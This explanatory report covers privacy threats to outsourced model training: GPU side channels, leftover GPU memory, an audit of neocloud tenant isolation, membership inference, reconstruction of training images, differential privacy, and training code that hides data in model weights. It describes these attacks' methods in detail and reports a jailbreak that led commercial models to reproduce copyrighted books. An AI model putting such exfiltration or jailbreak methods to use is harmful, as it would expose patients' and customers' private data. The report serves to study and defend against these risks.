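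Later attacks use other signals. *DeepTheft* (2023) recovers the sequence of layers in a network running on an ordinary processor (CPU) by reading the processor's energy counter. Across thousands of architectures, it scored 99.75 per cent on an accuracy measure based on how many changes would turn the recovered sequence into the real one. Well-run systems let only administrators read the energy counter, but the attack worked almost as well with the processor's clock frequency.

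*Energon* (2025) extends the attack to GPUs and to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The attacker needed only an ordinary user account to read the GPU's power and temperature. The attack identified the model's family in more than 89 per cent of cases on average and got details such as the number of layers right every time. The targets were publicly available models, so the attacker was choosing among known candidates. A private design would probably be harder to recover.

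Customers who rent a whole GPU can still share hardware with others, because the GPUs in one server exchange data over fast common links. *NVBleed* (2025) shows that a program on one GPU can detect traffic from another through slowdowns in the links or counters that report on them. The attack identified which of 18 applications was running, scoring up to 97.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It did not recover the model's architecture. The leak also crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud, which customers expect to be isolated from each other.

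Physical attacks require someone near the machine, such as a technician or the building's owner. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two such attacks. In 2022, Maia and colleagues held a three-dollar magnetic sensor against a GPU's power cable and recovered the network's layers from a single query. In a 2026 attack, Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at longer range. Some physical attacks recover the weights, which amounts to copying the model.

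Side channels can also expose the data a network processes, though the evidence here concerns finished models, not training. Gargiulo and Kulp mention two attacks that reconstruct users' text from mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks leaves a trace that reveals much of the text. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks that rebuild input images from the power use of FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that some clouds rent out. An FPGA running a small network gives a much simpler signal than a data-centre GPU processing a large batch, so the hospital's X-rays would not necessarily leak in this way.

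Research on these leaks continues. *PolicySniff* (November 2026) concerns inferring an AI agent's internal state from its use of a shared GPU. A side channel offers little to a provider that can already read the plaintext. It is more useful to other customers on the same hardware, the data centre's landlord, visitors to the site, or a provider whose customer has encrypted the data inside the chip. Encryption leaves that last opening because NVIDIA does not promise that its secure GPU mode prevents side-channel leaks.

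### Data left behind in GPU memory

Data can also leak between programs that use the same GPU one after the other. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaif of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals. GPUs have a small, fast scratch area called local memory, and some did not clear it between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left there.

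In one experiment, a language model ran under one account and a spying program under another. For each question put to a model with 7 billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the program collected about 181 MB of data left in GPU memory and could reconstruct the answer with high precision. The model was already trained, but training uses the same memory, so fragments of activations computed from an X-ray, for example, could remain there too.

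The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Sorensen and Khlaif did not find it in the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm chips they tested. This is reassuring for most people who rent GPUs for training, since most of those GPUs come from NVIDIA. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 processors but left some older devices exposed. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver software. AMD announced driver updates with a new mode that clears local memory and stops programs from running side by side. An administrator has to turn this mode on, so customers who share an AMD GPU would need to ask their provider whether it is on.

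### The SemiAnalysis audit

In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had reached other customers' information at GPU clouds by much simpler means than side channels, which take skill and patience. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the firm's tests from April to July on neoclouds, which are specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave. The team tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth, using the access that any customer would have. It checked whether providers had installed published fixes and configured their systems correctly, and did not look for new flaws. Some of the flaws it found had been public for more than three years.

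Several layers failed, though not all of them at any one provider as a rule.

| Layer | What had gone wrong | What another tenant could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management controllers inside servers | The provider left their network open to customers | Details about other tenants |
| Ordinary network | Customers had no separate virtual networks | Details about other tenants |
| Fast network between GPU servers | Security keys were missing or wrong | Names of other customers' machines |
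| Storage | The servers did not enforce permissions properly | Details about other tenants |
| Monitoring | One key opened every customer's records | Usage data, project names and more |
| Containers and virtual machines | The software was out of date | Control of the shared server, and so of its other users |
| Cluster-management software | Customers shared it, and parts faced the internet | Other tenants' data, and the ability to run code in their accounts |

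The monitoring failure exposed the readings described earlier in this section to other customers. One provider gave the testers a dashboard for their four machines, but it also showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the key behind the dashboard could read every tenant's records, because only the display separated one customer's data from another's. The records included live GPU use, traffic between GPUs, disk use for each folder, and the names of projects and running programs. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

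A stranger with that key could have done the calculations above for every customer at once. They might have learned more from the names than from the numbers. For example, a hospital folder called "oncology-trial-2026" suggests a cancer trial, which nobody could learn from power readings.

The fast network between GPU servers had configuration problems at more than one provider. Many clusters use InfiniBand, which uses numeric keys to control which machines can see one another. At one provider, the testers' machines were correctly in a private group, but the default group that covers everyone was still active. A standard diagnostic query returned 532 machine names and network endpoints, including those of other customers, and the testers stopped there. On another cluster, the keys were so badly set that the testers could see 80 machines but could not run a basic test between their own four.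 That provider also held a single key that gave it administrator access to every machine in the cluster.

In April, SemiAnalysis's *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) had already reported this fault at two companies, FPT Smart Cloud of Vietnam and Ori, which has since become part of Radiant. At FPT, SemiAnalysis could see every other customer's endpoints. According to the August article, the marketing team of a provider in those earlier tests twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the finding, saying that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected a date.

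The most serious case involved Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns programs to machines. One provider ran a single Kubernetes system for several customers and used a product called vCluster to give each a separate control panel. The testers could see other customers' names and hardware. They then found that the installed software was more than two years out of date, that nothing properly blocked traffic between customers, and that a management service on every machine was reachable from the internet. These faults might have been minor alone, but together they created three possible ways to run code in another customer's account. The testers built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account of their own. The provider took months to fix the problem.

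Another tenant on that system was a company that sells access to language models, so its customers' prompts were also exposed, through a provider they had probably never heard of.

In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster, which makes the product, agrees with the diagnosis and explains that the provider had let customers share machines, against vCluster's instructions for public clouds. A separate control panel does not stop a program from breaking out onto a machine that two customers share. vCluster has an interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, in which each customer has its own machines. But it also acknowledges that providers can easily make such mistakes when they are rushing to bring new GPUs into service.

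### Containers as a barrier

Many clouds separate customers' programs with containers, which give each program its own files but share one operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of. Nanos and colleagues tested for a flaw in the NVIDIA software that connects containers to GPUs. NVIDIA had fixed the flaw in 2025, but several providers were still running the old version, and there the test program escaped from its container with administrator rights.

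Those providers ran each container inside a virtual machine, and the testers escaped the container but did not try to escape the virtual machine. If several customers' containers had shared a server without virtual machines between them, the same escape would have let the testers reach the other customers' containers.

In their talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), researchers at the security company Wiz, used one container flaw in the same NVIDIA software to compromise more than ten cloud providers. The damage depended heavily on the design of the surrounding system. At Microsoft's Azure they gained no access to other customers. At Replicate they reached a limited amount of data, and the company noticed the attack. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service they could reach every tenant's models, passwords and source code. An image dataset on a service like Paperspace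 is at risk even if nobody copies it directly, because the stolen passwords may open the storage that holds it.

Even a large provider can fall behind on fixes. Azure passed all four version checks shown in one SemiAnalysis comparison, while an unnamed smaller provider failed all four. But in another test, Azure's GPU driver was older than the recommended version.

### How far the audit's findings extend

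The audit does not show how common any of these failures is. SemiAnalysis does not report how many providers failed at each layer, and the sample was not random, since the clusters came from providers that had agreed to a test for its public ratings. It also names few of the providers, so a customer cannot use the audit to check a particular company. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the full ratings published in September, reviewed 77 providers and tracked 323, so the 25 in the audit are a small part of the market.

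The findings could be biased in either direction. A provider that knows it will be graded has reason to offer its best cluster, in which case security would be worse than the tests suggest. But SemiAnalysis sells research to this industry and gave its article a provocative title, so it also has reason to feature the worst cases. The tests show what an attacker could have done, but they give no evidence that one did it, and none of the cases involves anyone reading another customer's training images. SemiAnalysis says that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one, so these holes should now be closed.

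At least one experienced buyer has formed a similar impression. Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in a post that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms" and that he had found only one safe enough for customers' work (Prior, 2026, *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*). He published no test results, and Databricks competes for some of the same business, so the post is only weak support for the audit.

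### Renting the whole server

A customer who rents whole servers does not share them with other customers at the same time, and Nanos and colleagues say that the leading AI laboratories do this when they use neoclouds. Renting whole servers does not protect against a badly configured network, a shared monitoring key, or the customers who use the same server before and after.

Some providers passed machines from one customer to another without reinstalling them, so data or altered software could remain. Even reinstalling may not be enough, because wiping a server's disks leaves the separate operating system on its network card untouched, and this card often enforces the separation between customers. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField card trusts the server's administrator. In a company's own data centre that person is an employee, but a customer who rents a bare server usually has administrator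 rights on it.

SemiAnalysis checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one server where a tenant could reach the card. That tenant might tamper with the rules that keep customers apart, or leave altered software on the card for the server's next customer. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that locks out the server's administrator, but the provider has to choose it. To be safe, the provider should also reinstall the card's software before handing the machine to a new customer.

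## Recovering training data from the finished model

Suppose the hospital deletes its X-rays from the provider's storage when training ends, but a checkpoint survives in a backup. The checkpoint holds 25 million weights and the optimiser's averages, not images, and none of those numbers belongs to any one patient. But the numbers depend on the training images, and researchers have spent more than a decade working out how to recover training data from models. An intruder who copied the checkpoint, or a government that ordered the provider to hand it over, could try the same methods.

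Attacks on a finished model range from confirming that a known X-ray was in the training set to rebuilding an unknown X-ray from the weights. Attacks meant to recover more information are generally less reliable.

### Why the weights keep traces of the images

Training changes the weights by subtracting gradients, so under the basic update rule

final weights = initial weights − learning rate × (sum of all the gradients),

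and each image adds to that sum on every pass. In the first layer of a simple network, where every neuron takes in every pixel, an image's contribution is the image itself multiplied by a number. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, use this to narrow down what the training data looked like. The change in each first-layer neuron's weights is a weighted sum of the training images, unless the developer also shrinks the weights at every step, a common practice called weight decay.

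A network trained on a single X-ray would therefore contain a scaled copy of it. With many images, the copies overlap and become hard to make out. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) inspected the 1,000 first-layer neurons of small networks trained on 500 images and found at most three or four that resembled a training image.

A network could in principle keep only what its training images have in common, but Shmatikov and Song argue in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* that modern networks keep more because they have far more capacity than their task needs. They cite as evidence networks that learned a dataset with random labels, which has no pattern to find, so the networks could only memorise the labels.

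The spare capacity also picks up features unrelated to the task. Shmatikov and Song found that the lower layers of a network trained to tell men from women in photographs also separated faces by race. Some networks trained to recognise gender or emotion formed internal representations of individual people, which let an attacker infer that a certain person's photos were in the training data. A pneumonia network might likewise learn to recognise a particular scanner or an unusual patient. The hospital probably wouldn't notice, because it would test the network only on its diagnoses.

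### Testing whether one image was in the training set

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, so the attack reveals only that it was included. That can be sensitive. In their survey of cloud-based networks, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from people with cancer, where showing that someone's record was included also shows that the person has cancer. The hospital's dataset also includes X-rays of healthy chests, so membership would reveal only that the person had an X-ray there.

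Most attacks that test whether an image was in the training set use the model's error on that image. A network usually does better on images it trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the image was in the set. But some images are easy even for networks that didn't train on them. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the image and some without, and checking which group's errors the target model's error resembles.

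*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA with 256 reference models against networks trained on 25,000 small photographs. It measured the share of training images LiRA identified while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set, since an attack with many false alarms is of little use. On one dataset, CINIC-10, LiRA identified 7.59 per cent of the training images when the attacker knew the training settings, the kind of data and the share of candidates that were in the training set, and 2.27 per cent without that knowledge.

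Golbari and colleagues say that attackers rarely have this knowledge, but a cloud provider may have most of it. The provider ran the training code, which contains the learning rate and the number of passes, and its storage records show roughly how many images there were. It also owns the GPUs it would need to train hundreds of reference models. It would still need similar X-rays for comparison, though a public chest X-ray collection might be close enough.

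*ImpMIA* also introduces an attack that needs no reference models. It relies on a result about certain networks trained until they classify every training image correctly. Their weights end up close to a weighted sum of gradients, apart from overall scale:

weights ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ.

Here g₁ is a gradient for the first training image, and so on. It measures how each weight affects the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score is above the runner-up's. The attacker computes this gradient for every candidate image and solves for the λ values. Training images should get large values and other images small ones.

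This attack found 5.32 per cent of the CINIC-10 training images at the same false-alarm rate, without any knowledge of how the network was trained. The test pool had 80,000 images, including the 25,000 training images, so the attack would correctly identify about 1,330 training images, miss the other 23,670, and wrongly flag five or six images that were not used in training. Such an attack would probably fail to identify most of the hospital's patients. Patients whose X-rays lie near the boundary between the two diagnoses would be the most exposed, because these images get the largest λ values.

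*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) reports that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, because the best strategy depends mainly on the model's error. This suggests that a provider's main advantage is knowing how the model was trained. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a white-box attack and gives insider access as one realistic case. It notes that membership is harder to detect when a model does about as well on new images as on its training images.

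### Testing for a person or a kind of image

An attacker who doesn't have the exact image can still test whether a whole class of images, such as photographs of one person, was in the training data. Sharma and Chen call this a class-membership attack. The attacker collects new images of the class, runs them through the model and counts how often it assigns each label. A face-recognition model trained on ten people should give nearly all new photographs of one of those people the same label, but should spread photographs of a stranger over several labels.

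Sharma and Chen measure the spread with the Fano factor, the variance of the label counts divided by their mean. Suppose the attacker sends 100 photographs to a model with ten labels, so that the mean count is 10. If 91 photographs get one label and each of the other nine labels gets one photograph, then

variance = (81² + 9 × 9²) ÷ 10 = 729

Fano factor = 729 ÷ 10 = 72.9.

If every label gets ten photographs, the variance and the Fano factor are both 0. The Fano factor is highest, at 90, when all 100 photographs get the same label.

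On unprotected models, classes from the training data had significantly higher Fano factors than other classes (p ≤ 0.001). The attack needs only the predicted labels, so it also works with black-box access.

The experiment seems to have been easy, because the outside classes came from other datasets, such as pictures of clothing for a model trained on handwritten digits. Telling one person's face from another's would be harder. A classifier must also choose one of its labels for every image, so it might give the same wrong label to every picture of something unfamiliar. Sharma and Chen acknowledge that a high Fano factor may instead come from a closely related class, such as a relative of someone in the training set.

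The hospital's model has only two labels, and neither identifies a person. But the same attack could reveal what the labels mean, even if the hospital had replaced "pneumonia" and "normal" with numbers before uploading the images. The provider could run public X-rays of known pneumonia patients through the model and see which number the model outputs.

A model's weights can also reveal the mix of subjects in its training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of a language model's training text came from each subject area, using only the model's weights and some reference models. The average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2-Small, where the shares add up to 1. Both are small, old models. If the method works on larger ones, a provider could estimate how much of a customer's text was legal or medical, for example, even after the customer had deleted the text.

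### Building a picture of a class

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to build an input that resembles a class or person it was trained on. With a network that detects pneumonia, for example, the attacker starts with random pixels, measures the network's confidence that the image shows pneumonia, and adjusts each pixel slightly to raise that confidence. This works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the best adjustments directly. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to work by Fredrikson and colleagues on inferring patients' genetic markers from a medical model.

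The attacker's result depends on how similar the members of the class are. In a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the result may look like that person. The hospital's pneumonia class contains thousands of patients, so the result would probably look like a blurred chest that matches no particular patient. Haim and colleagues tried model inversion on networks trained on small photographs and handwritten digits, and got noisy, blurry images of each class. They also tried it on a toy dataset of 20 points in a plane, where it found 7 of them.

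Searches that start from random pixels usually end in noise, so most methods add a constraint, such as smoothness, or search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator makes the result look more realistic, but some of the detail may come from the generator and not from the training data, so a convincing face could be the wrong person's.

### Rebuilding training images from the weights

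Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights alone. They used the same kind of equation as *ImpMIA*, but treated the images as unknown too. Their program starts with random images and random λ values, multiplies each image's gradient by its λ, and adds up the results. It then adjusts the images and λ values until the total matches the model's weights. On the toy dataset it found all 20 points.

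The main experiment used two three-layer networks, one trained on 500 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels to distinguish vehicles from animals, and the other on 500 handwritten digits to distinguish odd from even. The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. It could find only images near the boundary between the two classes, because in theory all other images have a λ of zero and contribute nothing to the final weights.

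The set-up favoured the attacker. Each network went through its training set a million times, far more than normal, and started from unusually small weights, which also improved the results. The researchers ran the attack 100 times, produced 100,000 candidate images, and picked out the best by comparing them with the real training images. A provider with only a checkpoint couldn't make that comparison. It could throw out obvious noise, but it would have to guess which plausible images were real.

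Larger datasets are harder to recover because each pixel of each training image is an unknown, and each weight gives only one equation. The vehicle network had about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 photographs had about 1.5 million pixel values, so there were more equations than unknowns. The hospital's network has 25 million weights. If its 100,000 X-rays are each 224 by 224 pixels, they contain about 5 billion unknowns. The weights could determine at most about 500 such images, unless the attacker had further information about the images.

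Real images have structure that can often help with recovery. Tansley and colleagues prove that, for a simple type of network, how large the network must be for recovery depends on the number of independent directions in which the data varies, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Their method also uses the weights from before training, which a provider may have in an early checkpoint. They tested it on only 10 and 100 photographs.

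However, having enough equations does not guarantee a single answer. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that many different datasets can fit the same weights equally well. Two training images with the same label that activate the same neurons can be blended into one without affecting the fit. One image can also be split into two that differ from it in opposite directions. If the training images don't vary in every possible direction, there is no limit to how different the false dataset can be from the real one. An attacker who uses only the equations cannot tell which dataset is real.

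Haim and colleagues succeeded because they also knew the range of values that pixels could take. Refael and colleagues removed that advantage by adding a constant to every pixel before training. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague features of a few training images, and after a shift of 5 they failed completely. This suggests a simple defence, but Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer the shift from the model. A provider could also read the shift in the training code, unless the hospital shifted the images before uploading them.

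Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, while Haim and colleagues found that longer training gave better reconstructions. The two findings may be compatible, since Haim and colleagues had extra knowledge about pixels.

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies networks whose weights do determine the training images near the boundary. A network that only adds and multiplies by constants reveals a weighted sum of its training images, never the individual ones. Ordinary networks behave this way towards images that activate the same neurons, which seems to be why merging works. Shen and colleagues prove that the individual images become recoverable if each neuron raises its input to the third power or higher and the network is wide enough. For photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, their condition requires at least 4.7 million neurons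 in a single layer, or about 14.5 billion weights. Exact recovery is therefore possible in principle, but a network that large would be impractical for classifying such small photographs.

Golbari and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 attack, note that reconstructions of this kind have worked only on datasets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple networks. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), which extended the attack to models with more than two classes, still used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. All of these experiments were much smaller in scale than the hospital's case, a ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 X-rays.

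### Small datasets are the exception

A hospital that wants to detect a rare disease may have only ten patients who have it. Developers with so little data usually take a network already trained on a large public dataset and train only its last layer or two on their own images. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) shows that an attacker can reconstruct those images from the trained network.

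One attack used 2.56 million small classifiers, each trained on a different handful of known images, to train another neural network that takes a classifier's weights and produces one of its training images. An attempt counted as a success if the result was close enough to a real training image, with the threshold set so that only 1 per cent of attempts would succeed by coincidence.

| Training images | Success with 10 images | Success with 40 images |
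|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Small photographs of objects and animals | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

In the ten-image face test, each classifier was trained on just one picture of the person it was meant to recognise. The attack needs the classifier's weights and training method, the number of training images, and other images of the same general kind. Training the image-producing network took up to 72 hours on a single gaming graphics card, so a cloud provider could easily do this. The attack still worked to some extent when Maciazek and Allison prepared it using photographs from a different collection, succeeding 17.1 per cent of the time, against 4.4 per cent by chance.

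Success falls quickly as the dataset grows. With 40 images, a generic picture of the right class is more likely to resemble one of them by chance, so the attacker learns less from a match. Refael and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Runkel and colleagues that found a similar problem with other attacks, which can produce plausible images that were never in the training data. Someone might then mistake a real person's resemblance to one of these images for evidence of a data leak.

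### Models that generate images and text

Image generators and language models learn to produce data like their training data, so an attacker can sometimes recover training data just by prompting the model. Refael and colleagues list several demonstrations, including Carlini and colleagues' 2023 work on extracting training images from diffusion models.

The most recent evidence comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026), which reports that earlier research had extracted large amounts of copyrighted text from models with public weights. Ahmed tested four commercial models with their normal safeguards in place: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. After a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass those safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes reproduced entire books almost word for word, with one score of 95.8 per cent. All four models date from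 2025 and have since been superseded, but the results show how much text a model's weights can hold.

A provider with the weights of a customer's language model could avoid some of these safeguards, such as filters that run outside the model. But a well-known book probably appears many times in a training set, while a patient's letter may appear once, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could recover the letter as easily.

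### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise added during training. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

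This formula directly limits membership inference. Let D include a particular X-ray, let D′ omit it, and let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say the X-ray was included. The left side is the attacker's success rate, and the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. If the attacker accepts one false alarm in 10,000 and δ is small enough to ignore, an ε of 1 limits the success rate to about 0.027 per cent. An ε of 8 allows a success rate of up to 30 per cent, which is higher than any rate Golbari and colleagues measured.

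The usual training method, DP-SGD, comes from a 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues. It changes the ordinary training cycle in two ways. The program computes a separate gradient for each image and scales down any gradient longer than a fixed length C. This step, called clipping, stops an unusual X-ray from having an outsized effect. The program then adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients:

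new weight = old weight − learning rate × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size.

The noise added to each sum of gradients is large enough to obscure whether any one image contributed to it. The usual analysis assumes that an attacker sees every noisy sum, so the privacy guarantee covers every checkpoint and the final model. It also covers the optimiser's averages if the program computes them from the noisy sums. This protection matters because attackers can sometimes rebuild images from gradients without noise.

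### What the noise costs and what it leaves exposed

Noise makes a model less accurate, especially when there are few training images. The amount of noise added does not depend on the batch size, so dividing by 1,000 images leaves a hundredth of the noise that dividing by 10 does. Maciazek and Allison found how much noise would cut the success rate of their own attack to 1.5 per cent, the level at which they considered it stopped. That much noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training images, and by slightly more than 10 percentage points with 40 images.

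These are worst cases. Maciazek and Allison say that, with enough data, earlier work found little or no loss of accuracy when defending against an attacker who knew all but one of the training images. A model trained on the hospital's 100,000 X-rays would probably lose much less accuracy than one trained on a rare-disease dataset. However, a rare diagnosis within a large dataset has the same problem as a small dataset, because there are few images to outweigh the noise.

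The noise that stopped the attack did not always provide a strong formal guarantee. For photographs, noise giving an ε of 15.5 was enough with 10 images, and 41.8 was enough with 40. At 15.5, e^ε is more than five million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The attack failed because it was much weaker than the attacker the guarantee assumes. A better attack might succeed against the same model, so a hospital that chooses ε by testing known attacks is relying on nobody finding one.

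Differential privacy also protects single records, not facts about groups. Sharma and Chen point out that class-membership attacks still work on models trained this way, unless the model is too inaccurate to be useful. A model used to diagnose pneumonia must learn to recognise it, and an attacker can find out that it has. If a patient has ten X-rays in the dataset, an ε of 1 per image weakens to an ε of 10 for the patient. Hospitals can avoid this by counting all of a patient's images as one record, but that requires more noise.

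Differential privacy does not hide the images from the provider during training. The program needs the original X-rays to compute the gradients, and it adds the noise afterwards, on the provider's own machine. Sharma and Chen therefore consider the method unsuitable for protecting outsourced training by itself. It helps if the provider did not look at the images during the job and later has only the checkpoint, or if someone else steals or buys the model. Even then, it works only if the noise was added, and a malicious provider could leave it out or alter the training so that the model memorises more.

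## Tampering with training so that the model leaks

A provider that can already read the hospital's X-rays gains little by altering the training job. Tampering is more useful when the provider cannot see the X-rays, for example because the hospital trains on its own machines or on rented hardware that blocks the provider's access. If the hospital runs training code that someone else wrote, that code still reads every X-ray. Even if the code cannot send the X-rays anywhere, it can hide them in the weights, and the hospital then releases them when it publishes the model.

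*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) was the first paper to study how tampering with training can make a model leak its training data. The adversary supplies the training code but never sees the data or observes the training. The customer tests the model, accepts it if it is accurate, and then either publishes the weights or lets outsiders send it inputs. The adversary could be a developer who sells code in an online marketplace for training algorithms, or someone who has compromised a widely used software library.

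### Hiding images in the weights

Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit number, which is more precise than they need. In the simplest attack, the code trains the model normally and then overwrites the last bits of every weight with training data. Overwriting the last 16 bits changes a weight by less than 1 per cent.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the hospital's network, has 11.7 million weights. With 16 spare bits in each, it can hold

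11,700,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 23,400,000 bytes, or about 23 MB.

An image in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, takes up 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, so the network has room for about 7,600 of them, or 15 per cent of the 50,000 training images. The hospital's ResNet-50 could hold about 50 MB, enough for roughly 1,000 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. Compressing the images would make room for more, and the model file would stay the same size.

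Song and colleagues also hid data without using the last bits of the weights. One method adds a term to the error that training minimises, so that the weights correlate with the pixel values of chosen images. Another uses a similar term to push each weight above or below zero, so that its sign stores one bit. Both terms look much like regularisers, the standard penalties that developers add to keep weights small.

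The fourth method works even if the adversary can only query the model. The code adds synthetic images to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data. The network memorises these labels while learning its real task. The adversary later generates the same images, submits them to the model and reads the data from the predicted labels.

The table gives results for a network with 460,000 weights that identifies gender from photographs of faces. The hidden images are greyscale, 50 by 50 pixels. The first count assumes no compression and 20 overwritten bits per weight.

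| Where the data is hidden | Faces hidden | Test accuracy | Average pixel error, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (normal training) | 0 | 97.44% | – |
| Last bits of the weights | About 460 | 97.33% | 0 |
| Correlation with pixel values | 200 | 97.27% | 15.0 |
| Signs of the weights | 25 | 97.45% | 0.15 |
| Labels of synthetic images | 17 | 96.94% | 11.4 |

A text classifier leaked even more of its training data. The last bits of its weights held 70 per cent of the training documents in compressed form, and its accuracy was 80.60 per cent, against 80.58 without tampering. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. The synthetic-image method reduced it by up to 3.7 percentage points on a network that recognises 530 people. But a customer who has only the tampered model doesn't know how accurate it would have been without tampering.

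Hiding large images in labels is slow. Song and colleagues reduced each pixel to 16 shades, which take four bits, and a model with two possible answers gives one bit per query. A 50 by 50 face therefore needs 10,000 synthetic images. A full X-ray from the hospital would need about 200,000, twice the size of the hospital's real dataset, and the longer training time might reveal the attack. A thumbnail or a list of patient names would need far fewer.

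### Hidden medical scans that survive rounding

Data hidden in the last bits of the weights is easy to destroy. Song and colleagues suggest replacing those bits with random noise, which does not affect accuracy, and *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that standard model optimisation also destroys the data. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which many developers do anyway to save memory, has much the same effect.

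Recent attacks on medical data get round this. They target secure platforms that let outside researchers train on patient scans but not download them, so the adversary is a researcher and not a cloud company. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025), a neural network compresses the scans into short codes, which the adversary hides in the exported model. Possible defences are adding noise to the weights or training the model a little more before export, though the adversary can make the codes more resistant to noise by stealing fewer images.

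Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, turn each image into 512 ordinary numbers that look like the random values a network starts with. They put these numbers in the network as its starting weights and then train it normally. Small changes to a weight blur the recovered image slightly, whereas a single flipped bit can ruin a compressed file. A 30 MB model held 99 brain MRI scans of 153 slices each:

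99 × 153 × 512 ≈ 7.8 million numbers, or nearly every weight in the model.

The images remained recoverable after rounding to 8 and even 4 bits, after deleting 40 per cent of the weights, and after further training. In a test on chest X-rays, 1,641 images took up about a tenth of the model, and accuracy fell from 72.4 to 71.2 per cent. The recovered X-rays were only approximate, scoring 64 on a similarity scale where 100 means identical. Thellier and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify a patient from them, nor did they test differential privacy. The usual guarantee of differential privacy would not cover this attack, because it assumes that the starting weights contain nothing private.

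Tampering can leak a customer's training settings as well as images. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), malicious software between the training program and the hardware writes these settings into the finished weights. An accomplice can read them from the published model without a GPU.

### Poisoned records that expose other people's

An adversary who can only add records to the training set can still make the other records easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a majority vote among the most similar training images.

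Suppose the classifier takes a majority vote of the five nearest training images, and an adversary with a copy of one patient's pneumonia X-ray wants to know whether it is in the training set. The adversary adds four copies of the X-ray, two labelled "pneumonia" and two labelled "normal", plus a nearly identical image labelled "normal", and then queries the classifier once with the X-ray. If the patient's X-ray is in the set, the five nearest images are that X-ray and its four copies, so the classifier returns "pneumonia" by three votes to two. If it is not, the near-copy takes the fifth place and the classifier returns "normal" by three votes to two.

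The same approach also helps an attacker against neural networks, although they do not break ties as cleanly. Tramèr and colleagues added eight images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 and raised the success rate of membership inference on a chosen image from 7 to 59 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Adding 64 sentences to a language model's training text cut the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning helps most with the records that are hardest to detect without it.

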